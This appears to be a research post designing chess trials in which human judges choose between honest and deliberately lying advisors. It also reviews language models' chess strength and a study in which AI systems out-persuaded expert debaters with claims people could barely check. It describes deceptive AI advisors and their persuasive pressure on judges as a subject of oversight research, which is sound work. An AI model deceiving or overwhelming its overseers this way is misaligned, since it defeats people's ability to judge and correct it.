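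Muireall's experiment needs one person and a computer. The person first plays games with the help of one engine, then with stronger ones, to get a rating for each partnership. Next, the person plays with the help of two engines without knowing which is which. In one version, they see only each engine's best move and its evaluation. In another, they can look at lines of play, and in a third they can use the engines however they like, including playing them against each other. If the person can tell the engines apart, their rating with both should be close to their rating with the better one alone.

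People may find it easier to tell which of two engines is stronger when they are rated 1800 and 2100 than when they are rated 2700 and 3300, although the second gap is twice as large. They might even side with the weaker engine because it agrees with them more often. If so, a judge who follows a liar may not have been deceived in any interesting sense, since the same judge would also have chosen the weaker of two honest advisors. Testing this is complicated because strong engines draw more often, and deliberately weakened engines make mistakes that people wouldn't. Muireall doubted that any result would change minds about the larger questions of AI risk, but a trial of deceptive advisors needs a baseline with honest ones to show how much harm the lying adds.

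### What real AI advisors would change

An engine used as the advisor in a trial would be far stronger than any human, but it would offer only moves, lines and evaluations. Language models can give reasons, and they now play well enough to advise most club players. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* estimates each model's strength on the Lichess scale from 32 games.

| Advisor | Estimated rating | First move not a mistake | Whole line free of mistakes |
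|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2071 | 86.8% | 61.5% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 2201 | 89.0% | 63.0% |
| QUEEN | 2697 | 97.1% | 66.6% |

QUEEN, the paper's own system, joins a small language model to a chess engine's neural network. The percentages come from 1,000 ordinary positions. A move counts as a mistake if it lowers the expected winning rate by at least 10%. QUEEN's rating is close to 2730, the median for grandmasters on Lichess, but a third of its lines contain a mistake.

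Better play did not bring better explanations. GPT-5.6-Sol graded the explanations from 1 to 5 on whether they used chess ideas correctly and invented nothing. It gave QUEEN 2.76, Gemini-3.1-Pro 3.30 and itself 3.61, though it may have favoured its own way of explaining. No human players rated the explanations.

Models are less impressive on hard single positions. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) has 100 new positions, each with one best move, and no leading model scored above 40% when the benchmark was released in December 2025. Those results are older than the models in the table. Epoch AI has since released a second version and reports broadly similar scores for the models it retested.

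People also found the puzzles hard. Five players tried 20 each and got 58% right overall. The players rated 2400 and 2035 both got 75%, while one rated 2265 got 50%. Twenty positions evidently do not sort players by strength, which fits Muireall's point. Honest human advisors of that strength, working without an engine, would often recommend the wrong move in such positions.

Machine advisors might also be more persuasive than the people who stood in for them. AI has already outperformed human experts at persuasion, though Aphyer, one of the liars in the first full game, guessed that games of social deception, which take a related skill, would be among the last things at which AI became superhuman. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 6,923 people. In the main ones, participants rated their agreement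 with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. Elite competitive debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The AI systems also raised more than three times as much money for a charity as professional canvassers did.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate, and people could barely tell when a partner's claims were false. Most of the persuasive effect was gone after five to ten months, but that wouldn't help a judge who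 has to choose a move within minutes.

Judging advice should be easier in chess than in these conversations, where the policy questions had no right answer, nobody argued the other side, and participants had no board on which to test a claim. Still, a deceptive advisor that can produce twelve plausible lines in a second puts far more pressure on a judge's time than Blake put on Max. A trial with AI advisors should therefore limit how much they write. Otherwise the results will partly depend on how fast the judge can read.

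### A design that could give an answer

The following trial would cost little for a study with human participants. Its numbers are suggestions and should be adjusted after a small pilot.

The organiser prepares 60 positions by Epoch AI's method, in which engines play out games from random openings and a full-strength engine then finds moments where a player missed the only good move. The method already removes obvious captures. For each position the organiser adds a tempting wrong move, which club players would often choose according to Maia, a program trained to predict human moves. The wrong move should be at least two pawns worse and change the likely result. Its refutation becomes visible within two moves in 20 positions, within five in another 20, and only later in the remaining 20, to test whether a rival advisor still helps when the refutation is further away.

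Forty judges take part in each of three rating bands, 800 to 1100, 1300 to 1600 and 1800 to 2100, with all ratings from the same website. All bands face the same advisors, so a difference between bands reflects the judges' ability. The organiser supervises the sessions to keep judges from using chess engines.

**Advisors.** An engine supplies both moves, and one language model writes the case for each. The engine also checks the honest lines and sends back any that contain a mistake. A single advisor gets 150 words, and two opposing advisors get 75 each, so the judge always has the same amount to read.

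Every judge sees ten positions in each of six conditions, and the organiser rotates the positions so that each appears equally often in every condition.

| Condition | What the judge receives |
|---|---|
| Alone | No advice |
| Honest control | One advisor, known to be honest, with reasons |
| One advisor, move only | A recommendation that is a lie half the time |
| One advisor, reasons | The same, with an argument |
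| Two advisors, moves only | The good and the bad move, unlabelled |
| Two advisors, reasons | The same, with an argument for each |

This gives 400 choices per condition in each band, or 1,200 across the three bands. Comparing 60% with 70% requires 356 independent choices per condition, so a single band would barely be large enough and might be too small after allowing for repeated choices by the same people. The three bands together leave a comfortable margin.

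Judges get two minutes for half of the positions in each condition and eight minutes for the rest. The clock restarts with every position, so they don't have to ration time over a whole game, as Max did. Sixty positions take five hours, which are best spread over several days.

**Payment.** Judges receive an hourly wage and a bonus for one position drawn at random, as in the Lebanese experiment. They choose a move and state their confidence c that it is the best one. If r is 1 for a right choice and 0 for a wrong one, the bonus in dollars is

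5r + 5[1 − (c − r)²].

A judge who is right at 75% confidence gets $9.69, and one who is wrong at 75% gets $2.19. The second term of the payment formula rewards judges for reporting their confidence honestly. Without the first term, a judge could collect the full amount by picking an obviously terrible move and reporting 0% confidence. At $20 an hour, wages for 120 judges would come to about $12,000.

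Judges record a first choice before they see any advice. The main result is how often judges choose the best move in each condition. The organiser also measures how often they switch to good and to bad recommendations, and how much expected score each final choice gives up relative to the best move. Publishing the planned comparisons in advance would stop anyone from choosing the flattering ones afterwards.

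A final session tests whether single-move accuracy carries over to a series. Each judge faces five extra positions with the same two advisors, one of whom always lies, and is told the answer after each. The series ends at the first mistake. If judges are right 80% of the time and don't improve as they go, about 33% should get all five right, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points for 120 series. A result near 57% would suggest that judges were learning which advisor to trust.
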